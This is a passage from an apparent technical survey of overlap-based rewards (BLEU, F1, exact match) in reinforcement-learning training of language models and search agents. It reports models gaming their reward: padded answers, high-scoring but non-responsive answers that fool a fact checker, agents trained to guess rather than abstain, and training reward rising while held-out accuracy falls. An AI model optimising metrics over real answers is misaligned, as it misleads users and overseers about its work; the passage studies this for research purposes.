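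Recent work on summarisation has tried other rewards. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) keeps the F1 formula but applies it to topics instead of words, and adds a reward for length. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains on several measures of quality and adjusts the scores during training so that a model can't do well on one measure at the expense of the rest. It reports better overall scores than ordinary GRPO, with less variation between measures.

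## Instruction following: a case where rewarding BLEU worked

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions using GRPO with BLEU as the reward, and the results came close to those of training with a reward model. Instruction following requires a chatbot to handle whatever a user types, such as a factual question or a request for a poem. This result is the best evidence against the common view that overlap rewards teach models to score well at the expense of quality. The damage seen in question writing and summarisation fits that view, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that overlap rewards led earlier models to write high-scoring text that wasn't fluent.

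### How BLEU scores an answer

BLEU compares sequences of one to four words. For each length $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the fraction of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

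Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ is the length of the reference. A sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it more often than that doesn't raise the score. With several references, a match with any of them counts, and $r$ is the length of the one closest in length to the answer.

BLEU has no recall term, so without the brevity penalty a four-word phrase copied from the reference would score 1. With the penalty, an answer half as long as the reference scores at most $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The penalty doesn't apply to answers longer than the reference, but their extra words lower precision. If an answer is twice as long as the reference, at most half of its words can match, which limits its score to about 0.5.

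*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even good open-ended answers often score near zero against a single reference. It recommends BLEU only for tasks with several diverse references and little variation among good answers. Low scores matter less in GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

### BLEU's agreement with people

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether the answers people prefer also get higher BLEU scores. They took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, and left out ties. They scored each answer against reference answers written by several language models, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer in each pair was the one the user preferred. Random guessing would match the users' preferences half the time.

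| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% where it reports the study. BLEU with five references therefore scores either 1.4 or 3.4 points lower. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU comes close to the reward model on either figure.

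When a weak model wrote the references, BLEU was a worse guide than length alone. Agreement also fell as the difference in length between references and answers grew, with a correlation of −0.78 across the reference models. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that a very long reference leaves so many sequences unmatched that it obscures the differences between answers.

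Agreement rose with the number of references, up to five. But Claude's references were the fourth set added, so part of the rise may come from better references rather than more of them. A single Claude reference already gave over 72% agreement, so the other four added at most two points.

In a larger sample of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different.

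The 74% for BLEU is far above the 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE on summaries. One likely reason is that the two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair come from different chatbots, which often differ clearly in quality. In GRPO, BLEU has to rank several answers from the same model, which is probably harder and which the agreement study didn't test.

### The training runs

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 English prompts, most of them writing tasks, from the public dataset Tulu 3. Each prompt came with one reference answer. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers had the starting model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores as the training set. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass over this set, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens per prompt and making 1,250 updates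 in total.

The table gives averages over four sets of user requests, on a scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The starting models were base models, which their developers had not trained as chatbots. Llama was first fine-tuned on the 50,000 prompts because it was weak at answering requests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
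| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Official chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Rewarding BLEU improved all three models. It beat one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the same references for both Qwen models, but not for Llama. However, one pass of fine-tuning involves only about an eighth as many updates as the GRPO run. With equal updates, fine-tuning did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama.

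Training with random rewards, as a control, did not meaningfully improve the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. The control was worth running because other researchers had found that random rewards improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics.

On creative tasks, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU as the reward and 67.2 when trained with the reward model, even though training towards a single reference might be expected to hurt creative writing.

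### Human ratings and fact checks

Two of the paper's authors compared answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model, without knowing which was which. Over 120 prompts, one rater judged the BLEU-trained version's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second rater preferred the reward-model version's answer in the other 47.5%, which is more often than they preferred the BLEU-trained version's unless there were very few ties. The two versions seem roughly equal, but independent raters would make the result more convincing.

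Chang and colleagues also used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each against Google results. Its score is an F1 over claims instead of words. Precision is the share of claims that the results support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target for the dataset, capped at 1.

| Questions | Fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
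| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU did best on two sets and about as well as the reward model on the third. But VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question. When asked the age of the world's oldest verified living person, the BLEU-trained model answered with Kane Tanaka, gave a birth date that the search results didn't support, and never stated an age. It also said that she had seen technological and social changes, and VeriScore counted these as two supported claims.

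After GRPO training with BLEU as the reward, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%. The word appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so BLEU hardly rewarded it. Models trained with the reward model used "Sure!" even more often, which suggests that GRPO strengthened a habit the Qwen models already had.

### Later tests by other researchers

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts and references by GPT-4o-mini. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B on five benchmarks:

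| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| GRPO, random reward | 12.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.3 |
| GRPO, reward model | 37.3 |

This confirms that rewarding BLEU can greatly improve a base model, but it did much worse here than both alternatives. Jiang and colleagues picked prompts at random instead of hard ones, which may have put BLEU at a disadvantage.

They also tested their own reward, which compares the order and number of important words in the answer and the reference. When they replaced it with the share of important words that appeared anywhere in the answer, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write very long answers, and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Like cover exact match, this simpler reward doesn't penalize extra words, whereas BLEU at least does so through precision.

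In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) evaluated the BLEU-trained models that Chang and colleagues had released. The BLEU-trained Qwen model averaged 19.7 across three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. Bhaskar and colleagues' model, which they trained from the same starting point with a reward model and no written-out reasoning, averaged 30.3. The two models' training prompts also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The BLEU-trained model scored higher on one of the four benchmarks, with 12.8 against 8.8.

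Reference answers may be more useful for guiding a model judge than for computing BLEU. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers using a reference, and report that this gave a better training signal than BLEU (*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*).

Faster scoring is a fairly weak argument for BLEU because it may save little training time overall. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU can score an answer up to 48 times faster than the smaller reward model. But in Jiang and colleagues' runs, a whole training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, presumably because most of the time is spent generating answers and updating the model.

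Results on other tasks are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that adding BLEU to the reward weakened Tibetan–Chinese translation. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, ROUGE and a similar score as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on one score usually improved it at the expense of the others, and training on BLEU gave the best average.

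### Why it worked, and what short answers lack

Good references are part of the explanation, but the training results don't simply follow the strength of the model that wrote them. Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with different references:

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and models) | 45.3 |
| Tulu 3 and four models together | 44.2 |
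| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from a small Llama model worked almost as well as Claude's, and five references per prompt did no better than one from Tulu 3. Training with Gemini's references barely changed the model's performance. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write only 512 during training, so most of its answers were probably too short regardless of content. An overlap reward seems to need competent references of a length the model can match.

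The length of the answers probably matters more. A long answer contains hundreds of word sequences, and many of them reflect its format or its facts. One prompt was a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer that users preferred scored 0.18, against 0.10 for the other, partly because it shared the language headings and the figure 6.1 with the reference. No single match decides the score, and changing one word in the middle of a 200-word copy of the reference lowers BLEU only from 1 to 0.99. BLEU can therefore reflect an answer's overall quality but barely drop when one fact is wrong.

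A short-answer F1 reward lacks this averaging, and replacing F1 with BLEU wouldn't add it. On the Warriors question, BLEU would penalise the correct short answers even more than F1 does. The answer with the wrong year would score 0.76, while the correct "Golden State Warriors" would score at most 0.37 because of the brevity penalty, and "Warriors" would score less than 0.01.

The choice of prompts also made a large difference. With 1,000 prompts in each set, training on hard prompts gave an average score of 45.3, random prompts 40.7, and medium prompts 38.8. Easy prompts gave 33.4, slightly below the starting model. The starting models' answers often had nothing to do with the request. When asked for four headlines about renewable energy, one wrote a programming exercise with some Korean in it. BLEU can easily separate a real attempt from an answer like that.

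This may be why Li and colleagues gained so little from using a ROUGE-L reward on models already trained to chat. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tried a BLEU reward on an official chat model, so their results show that it can teach a model to follow instructions, but not that it can improve a model that already follows them well.

Choosing hard prompts by their F1 would be riskier with short answers. A correct answer worded differently from the reference can score 0, so the selection would include many questions on which the reward is wrong.

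The biggest open question is whether rewarding BLEU would keep helping in a much longer run. ROUGE improved Stiennon and colleagues' summaries only up to a point, and Chang and colleagues didn't test whether BLEU has a similar limit. Their results contain a hint of one. Going from the 1,000 hardest prompts to the 5,000 hardest raised the average from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model but lowered it from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU. The differences are small and the extra prompts were easier, so chance or the choice of prompts could explain the result.

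Work on chest X-ray reports suggests that long runs need extra safeguards. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) used BLEU as the reward and beat earlier methods on both clinical accuracy and wording. To prevent collapse during long training, it regularly reset both the model and the KL penalty's reference model to the version with the best validation score. That score included a measure of clinical facts, so BLEU alone didn't decide which version to keep.

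## Search agents: F1 against exact match in three experiments

Work on search agents again applied overlap rewards to short answers, where one word can decide the score. Three experiments have compared F1 with exact match as the training reward. F1 did better in two of them. It did worse in the third, mainly because the agent stopped answering.

### What the agent does and what the reward sees

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model reads a question, reasons about it, and writes a search query between two markers. The training program pauses the model, runs the query, and adds the top few results to the model's context. The model then either searches again or writes its final answer between another pair of markers. The reward depends only on the text between the answer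 markers.

One question from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, asks when Nigeria's capital moved from Lagos to Abuja. Their agent searched once, found the date in an article about Abuja, and gave the reference answer, "12 December 1991". Other responses would have scored as follows:

| Agent's answer | EM | CEM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1991 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
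| December 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A 20-word sentence containing the full date | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| A wrong answer with no shared words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three scores, an agent that never answers earns the same as one whose answer is completely wrong.

### Why researchers adopted F1

R1-Searcher, a 7-billion-parameter search agent from 2025, wrote long answers with extraneous text when its developers used cover exact match as the reward. F1 discourages this padding, although it can still favour a short list of candidates when the agent is unsure.

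*ZeroSearch* gives nearly the same reason for choosing F1, though the reward it calls exact match was probably closer to cover exact match. The paper gives no formula for that reward, but R1-Searcher's results support this reading. The over-long answers are therefore a good reason to avoid cover exact match, but not the strict exact match that Search-R1 and other agents used.

The stronger argument for F1 over strict exact match is that F1 gives partial credit. An agent can learn from a reward of 0.8 for a nearly correct answer such as "December 1991".

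### Three comparisons with different winners

The table shows the average scores, in percent, of agents trained on each reward. The figures from Jayadas and colleagues are means over three runs of each version.

| Experiment | Parameters | Test score | F1 reward | EM reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 7 billion | CEM | 60.6 | 39.7 | 59.5 (CEM) |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 billion | EM | 39.1 | 42.2 | 42.9 (F1 with penalties) |
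| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8 billion | EM | 30.5 | 27.1 | 30.7 (F1 with a format floor) |

In each experiment, an agent trained on one score did worse on that score than an agent trained on a different one. R1-Searcher's F1-trained version scored higher on cover exact match than the version trained on cover exact match. The small agents trained on F1 scored higher on exact match than those trained on exact match. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained on exact match had an F1 of 49.6, against 47.1 for the agent trained on F1. A reward affects how well an agent learns as well as what it learns to aim for, and the score used for testing may not be the best one for training.

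R1-Searcher's 21-point gap between F1 and exact match is far larger than the gaps in the other two experiments, and it may not come from partial credit alone. The exact-match reward ran from −1 to 1, while the F1 reward ran from 0 to 1. The wider range makes no difference to GRPO if nothing else enters the score, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. But it doubles the weight of the answer relative to any other term in the reward. It also gives a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, which would discourage answering if leaving a question unanswered carried a smaller penalty. Jayadas and colleagues point out that the comparison was a side experiment with a single run per reward.

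#### Xu and colleagues' experiment

Xu and colleagues rebuilt Search-R1 and varied one part of its training at a time. They trained on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on those and five others. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that gets its baseline from a second network, the critic. The critic learns to predict the reward. PPO needed only one attempt per question, so there were no groups of attempts to compare.

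| Reward | EM, 7 billion | F1, 7 billion | EM, 3 billion | F1, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| EM | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The penalties took 0.1 off the reward if the agent didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer. With them, F1 went from the worst reward to the best at both model sizes. It beat exact match on all seven test sets at 3 billion parameters, but trailed on two of them at 7 billion. One of those two was Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so the 3-point difference there is about four answers.

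Early in training, before the F1 run became unstable, its answers were on average 18% longer than those of the exact-match run. This fits the scoring rules, since an otherwise perfect answer with one extra word loses all its reward under exact match but only part of it under F1. Xu and colleagues attribute part of F1's poor result to this extra length. However, length was probably a minor factor, because the two penalties are unrelated to length and adding them was enough for F1 to overtake exact match.

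#### Jayadas and colleagues' experiment

Jayadas and colleagues used a much smaller model and GRPO with five attempts per question. They trained only on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, which require the agent to link two to four facts from different articles. The same seven test sets contained 51,713 questions in all. Each run had a different random seed, which set the order of the questions and the sampling of answers, and all three rewards used the same three seeds. These are the exact-match scores of the best version saved in the first 180 updates:

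| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a format floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| EM | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

The untrained model scored 9.2, so training with each of the three rewards improved the agent a great deal. Exact match came last with every seed. If the rewards were equally good, the chance of this would be 3.7% (1 in 27), and the chance of any one of the three coming last every time would be 11%. The result is suggestive but could still be luck.

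Two of the three gaps between F1 and exact match are small, at 1.2 and 1.9 points. Jayadas and colleagues chose the best saved version using the same questions they report on, which inflates every figure, perhaps unevenly. Only the 6.9-point gap with seed 44 is clearly larger than that effect, and it shrank with more training, so exact match may partly just learn more slowly at first. After 310 updates, the exact-match agent reached 31.8, slightly above the 30.9 of the version with the floor but still below F1's 35.2.

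The F1 agents were also wordier. Their answers contained the reference plus extra text 6.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for agents trained on exact match. These shares were calculated by subtracting exact match from cover exact match. Some of these longer answers are probably good, but no human or model judge checked them.

### Groups in which every answer scores 0

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match did badly because a weak model produces many groups in which every attempt scores 0, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. F1 can still give the attempts different scores if some of them share a word with the reference.

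A rough calculation shows how serious this could be. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being an exact match, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability

$$(1-p)^G$$

Exact matches made up about 4.7% of attempts at the start of training and about 21% at their highest. If all questions were equally hard, this share of the groups would have taught the agent nothing:

| Attempts per group | At 4.7% exact matches | At 21% exact matches |
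|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 31% |
| 8 | 68% | 15% |
| 64 | 5% | less than 0.1% |

These shares are higher for real questions, which vary in difficulty, because the agent nearly always fails every attempt at the hardest ones. With five attempts per question, the agent probably learned nothing from at least four out of five questions at first.

Based on the table, another possible remedy is to keep exact match and sample more attempts per group. Jayadas and colleagues list group size among the things they didn't test. A group of 64 attempts takes about 13 times as much generation as a group of five, while F1 gives some spread in rewards without extra attempts, though only from word overlap.

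Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect. The exact-match runs had the smallest average updates with every seed, as expected if many groups contributed nothing. With two of the seeds, the exact-match agent's next-word probabilities also ended about as spread out as they had started, while those of most F1 agents became more concentrated. Other differences between the rewards could have caused both results.

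If the explanation is right, the advantage of F1 should shrink as models improve. An agent that gets 40% of its attempts exactly right would fail all five only 8% of the time, again assuming equally hard questions. Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agents got roughly 40% right. They were also trained with PPO, where a wrong answer still changes the model whenever the critic predicted a higher score. Partial credit was therefore less useful to them, which helps explain why F1 had no advantage in that experiment but doesn't explain why it did worse than exact match.

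### What a format floor pays for

The third reward in Jayadas and colleagues' experiment adds a floor under F1:

$$r = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if } F_1 > 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A completely wrong answer in the right format therefore earns 0.1. (Oddly, a long answer that shares one word with the reference can earn less than that. A 20-word answer with one word of a two-word reference has an F1 of 0.09.)

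The floor looks negligible beside a full mark of 1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its effect depends on the rest of the group:

| Five attempts at one question | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four valid but wrong, one malformed | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +0.5 for each valid one, −2 for the malformed one |
| One partly right, three valid but wrong, one malformed | 0.67, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +1.97, −0.39 for each wrong one, −0.80 for the malformed one |

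In the first group, the advantages would be the same if the floor were 1 instead of 0.1. The floor teaches format at full strength when no attempt earns credit for its answer, and has much less effect once one does.

With seed 42, the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact match rose by only 0.9 points, so few of the additional valid answers were right. With seed 44, exact match was 1.0 point lower with the floor than without it.

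The floor also makes training curves misleading. During training, people usually watch the average reward, and it is tempting to compare this number between runs. These are the figures for seed 44:

| Reward | Average reward at the start | Highest average reward | Highest exact-match rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.045 | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.072 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| F1 with a format floor | 0.113 | 0.358 | 20.5% |

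At the start, the three agents had similar exact-match rates, between 4.5% and 4.8%, but one had 2.5 times the average reward of another. F1 adds partial credit, and the floor adds 0.1 for every wrong answer in a valid format. The gap of 0.041 between the last two rows suggests that about 41% of attempts received the floor reward. The agent with the highest starting reward later had the lowest peak exact-match rate.

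Even within one run, the average reward can rise either because the agent gives more right answers or because it formats more of its wrong answers properly. Jayadas and colleagues therefore ranked the agents by exact match on the test questions.

### Why would an agent stop answering?

F1 did poorly in Xu and colleagues' experiment because the agent stopped giving answers. Whenever the average score dropped sharply, the share of attempts that contained an answer did too, while the accuracy of the answers it gave stayed fairly steady. The same happened with the 3-billion-parameter model.

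Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one. They think the agent therefore learns not to answer, which minimises risk and avoids complex reasoning.

This account is incomplete, because answering never earns less than silence under F1. Suppose the agent answers with probability $q$, and its answers have an average F1 of $m$. Its expected reward is

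$$J = qm, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dq} = m \ge 0$$

Answering more often raises the expected reward whenever any of the answers overlap with the reference. An agent that goes from always answering to answering half the time loses half its reward. The formula has no penalty for effort, and training maximises the average reward, so avoiding risk earns no bonus. On questions the agent can't get even partly right, answering and staying silent both score zero, so even there silence is no better than answering.

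The account also doesn't explain why exact match did better. Exact match gives zero in the same two cases and never scores an answer higher than F1 does, so it gives agents less incentive to answer. If incentives alone determined the outcome, agents trained on exact match should stop answering first.

In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on exact match did worse overall mostly because they failed to finish more often. On the multi-hop test questions, 22.8% of their attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for agents trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained on F1 with the floor. When they did finish, they did at least as well as the others. Among finished attempts with two searches, 38.6% were exactly right, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor.

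Jayadas and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Early in training, more than 60% of attempts hit the 8,192-token limit before reaching an answer. Under F1, an agent that finishes in time often gets some credit even if its answer is wrong, whereas under exact match a wrong answer earns no more than an attempt that was cut off. By the end of training, about 1% of attempts hit the limit with either F1 reward, compared with 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% with exact match, depending on the seed.

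Agents trained on exact match stopped answering in Xu and colleagues' paper too. In an earlier experiment, they used exact match with a prompt that told the agent to reason after every search result, and training collapsed. Asked when the first Curious George book came out, the collapsed agent found an article that gave 1941, then repeated "1941" in one block of reasoning after another without ever submitting it. (It would have earned nothing anyway, because the reference answer was 1939.)

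All this suggests that the silence came from unstable training more than from a preference built into F1. Noise in the updates or errors in the critic could start the drift, and the reward does little to reverse it once it has gone far. If a single adjustable number $z$ controls the probability of answering, through $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = m\,q(1-q)$$

This is $0.25m$ at $q = 0.5$ but only about $0.01m$ at $q = 0.01$, so the push back towards answering is 25 times weaker. An agent that rarely answers rarely gets the reward that would teach it to answer. This would explain why an agent that has stopped answering doesn't start again, but not why it stopped. The plain F1 agents of Jayadas and colleagues had no protection against this either, yet they never stopped answering, and the paper does not establish what triggers the collapse.

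### The missing control

The penalties that rescued F1 work whatever the cause of the silence. Xu and colleagues used

$$r = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Silence now costs at least 0.1, while a wrong answer after a search still costs nothing, so the agent has a reason to answer even when it has no chance of being right. The penalty for not searching has a less welcome side. An agent that already knows the answer and gives it straight away gets 0.9 instead of 1.

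Xu and colleagues conclude that F1 with these penalties outperforms exact match, but they did not train any exact-match run with the same penalties, so the penalties may account for the whole gain.

The nearest thing to the missing run comes from Jin and colleagues, who added a format reward to exact match. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2, or 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models, and a right answer in the wrong format lost the same amount. They used the question sets of Search-R1, as Xu and colleagues did. The table gives average exact match for base models and for the versions their developers had already trained to follow instructions:

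| Starting model | PPO, EM only | PPO, EM and format | GRPO, EM only | GRPO, EM and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3 billion, instruction-trained | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7 billion, base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7 billion, instruction-trained | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14 billion, base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14 billion, instruction-trained | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

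The format reward helped in eight of the twelve comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. It helped base models most, presumably because they have to learn the markers from scratch. With PPO at 3 billion parameters, the gain was much larger than the 2.4 points by which F1 with penalties beat plain exact match in Xu and colleagues' experiment. With PPO at 7 billion parameters, the format reward added only 0.3 points, but F1 with penalties led by only 0.7. Exact match with the same penalties might well have matched F1.

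Xu and colleagues also trained agents with REINFORCE, once with an exact-match reward and once with F1 and the penalties, and the lead for F1 with penalties was similarly modest. The average exact-match score over the seven test sets rose from 42.5 with the exact-match reward to 44.2 with F1 and penalties at 7 billion parameters, and from 32.8 to 33.1 at 3 billion. (The paper prints 43.7 instead of 42.5, apparently because it averages the single-hop and multi-hop means rather than the seven sets.) F1 with penalties scored slightly higher in every pairing, but always against a reward without penalties.

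### Training away "I don't know"

An agent that says it can't find the answer may be doing exactly what its user wants, unlike a broken agent that loops until it runs out of tokens. In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how reinforcement learning affects this kind of abstention. They took questions whose answers were in a large collection of Wikipedia passages, deleted the passages that supported the answer, and gave the agent a prompt that allowed it to abstain.

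Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 updates with exact match as the reward, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. It answered the rest even though the evidence was gone.

Yang and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, note that a wrong answer and a missing one both earn 0, but they draw the opposite conclusion. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so training should remove abstention. Their conclusion is the one that follows from the reward, and it applies at least as strongly to F1, since a guess that shares one word with the reference also earns some reward.

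Yang and colleagues tested released agents that others had trained on F1, including ZeroSearch and R1-Searcher, but didn't train one themselves. Run with their own prompts, these agents abstained on at most 0.1% of the questions with deleted evidence, partly because the prompts didn't offer abstention as an option. The abstention rate of Search-R1, which was trained on exact match, rose from 0.2% to 36.6% when the prompt allowed abstention.

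Some of the abstention lost in training was not useful. The models in these tests abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. The untrained model's 47% abstention rate therefore mostly reflected a general tendency not to answer, which would also have made it abstain on many questions it had the evidence to answer. Training removed that tendency, along with the model's slight ability to tell whether the evidence was there.

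To make abstention worthwhile, a reward has to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. An agent that is right with probability $p$ should answer when

$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, as in ordinary exact match, the threshold is 0 and the agent should always guess. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it should answer if it is more than 9% sure, and with $\lambda = 1$, if it is more than 50% sure.

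GRPO can cancel the size of the penalty for wrong answers, $\lambda$, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an agent makes five attempts at a question it can't answer, abstaining once and answering wrongly four times, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 10. In Yang and colleagues' tests with $\lambda = 0.1$, ordinary GRPO drove agents to abstain on 61% to 79% of questions they could have answered, within 50 updates. The training signal did teach these agents to avoid answering, but only because wrong answers were penalized. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the penalty at its intended size.

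Yang and colleagues also trained on questions with deleted evidence and gave full marks for abstaining on them. This training seems to matter as much as the penalty. In one series of runs, agents abstained on 31.3% of such test questions even with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), and on 44.9% with $\lambda = 0.2$. The higher penalty lowered accuracy on questions with intact evidence from 24.7% to 20.9%.

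Adding such a penalty to F1 would be harder, because someone has to decide which answers count as wrong. A cut-off on F1 would accept some wrong answers, like the Warriors of 2016, and penalize some correct ones.

Penalizing wrong answers also lowers an agent's score on the usual tests, which give no credit for abstaining. On the seven standard question sets, the agent trained with the penalty was right on 42.4% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 37.2% for the agent trained on exact match. But the penalized agent answered fewer questions, so its overall exact match was 33.8%, against 36.5% for the other.

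## Search agents whose scores and correctness moved apart in training

During training, the average reward can hold steady while the answers get worse. Test scores can also understate the quality of answers, because exact match and F1 fall when correct answers get longer. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of each problem. The book records one practitioner's training runs on a small budget. It is candid about failures but inconsistent in places, so its figures are weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons in the last section.

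### A steady reward and a falling score

Verma trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With correctness as the only reward, the agent levelled off below the published 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. Switching to F1 helped, but the agent still answered from memory or ignored what it had found. Verma then added four terms for behaviour:

$$r = F_1 + A, \qquad A = w_g G - w_c C - w_r R - w_a M$$

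$G$ is a grounding reward, which compares the answer's words with the retrieved passages. The other three terms are penalties for the number of searches ($C$), for repeated queries ($R$) and for malformed search commands ($M$). Each $w$ is a weight. This is how training went:

| Step | Training reward | Exact match on held-out questions | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% | grounding improving |
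| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% | grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | collapsed | bad | outputs grew until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | collapsed again | bad | Verma had doubled the length limit |

At step 1,000, the reward showed no sign of a problem. Verma found the drop in exact match only by computing that metric separately on questions outside the training set.

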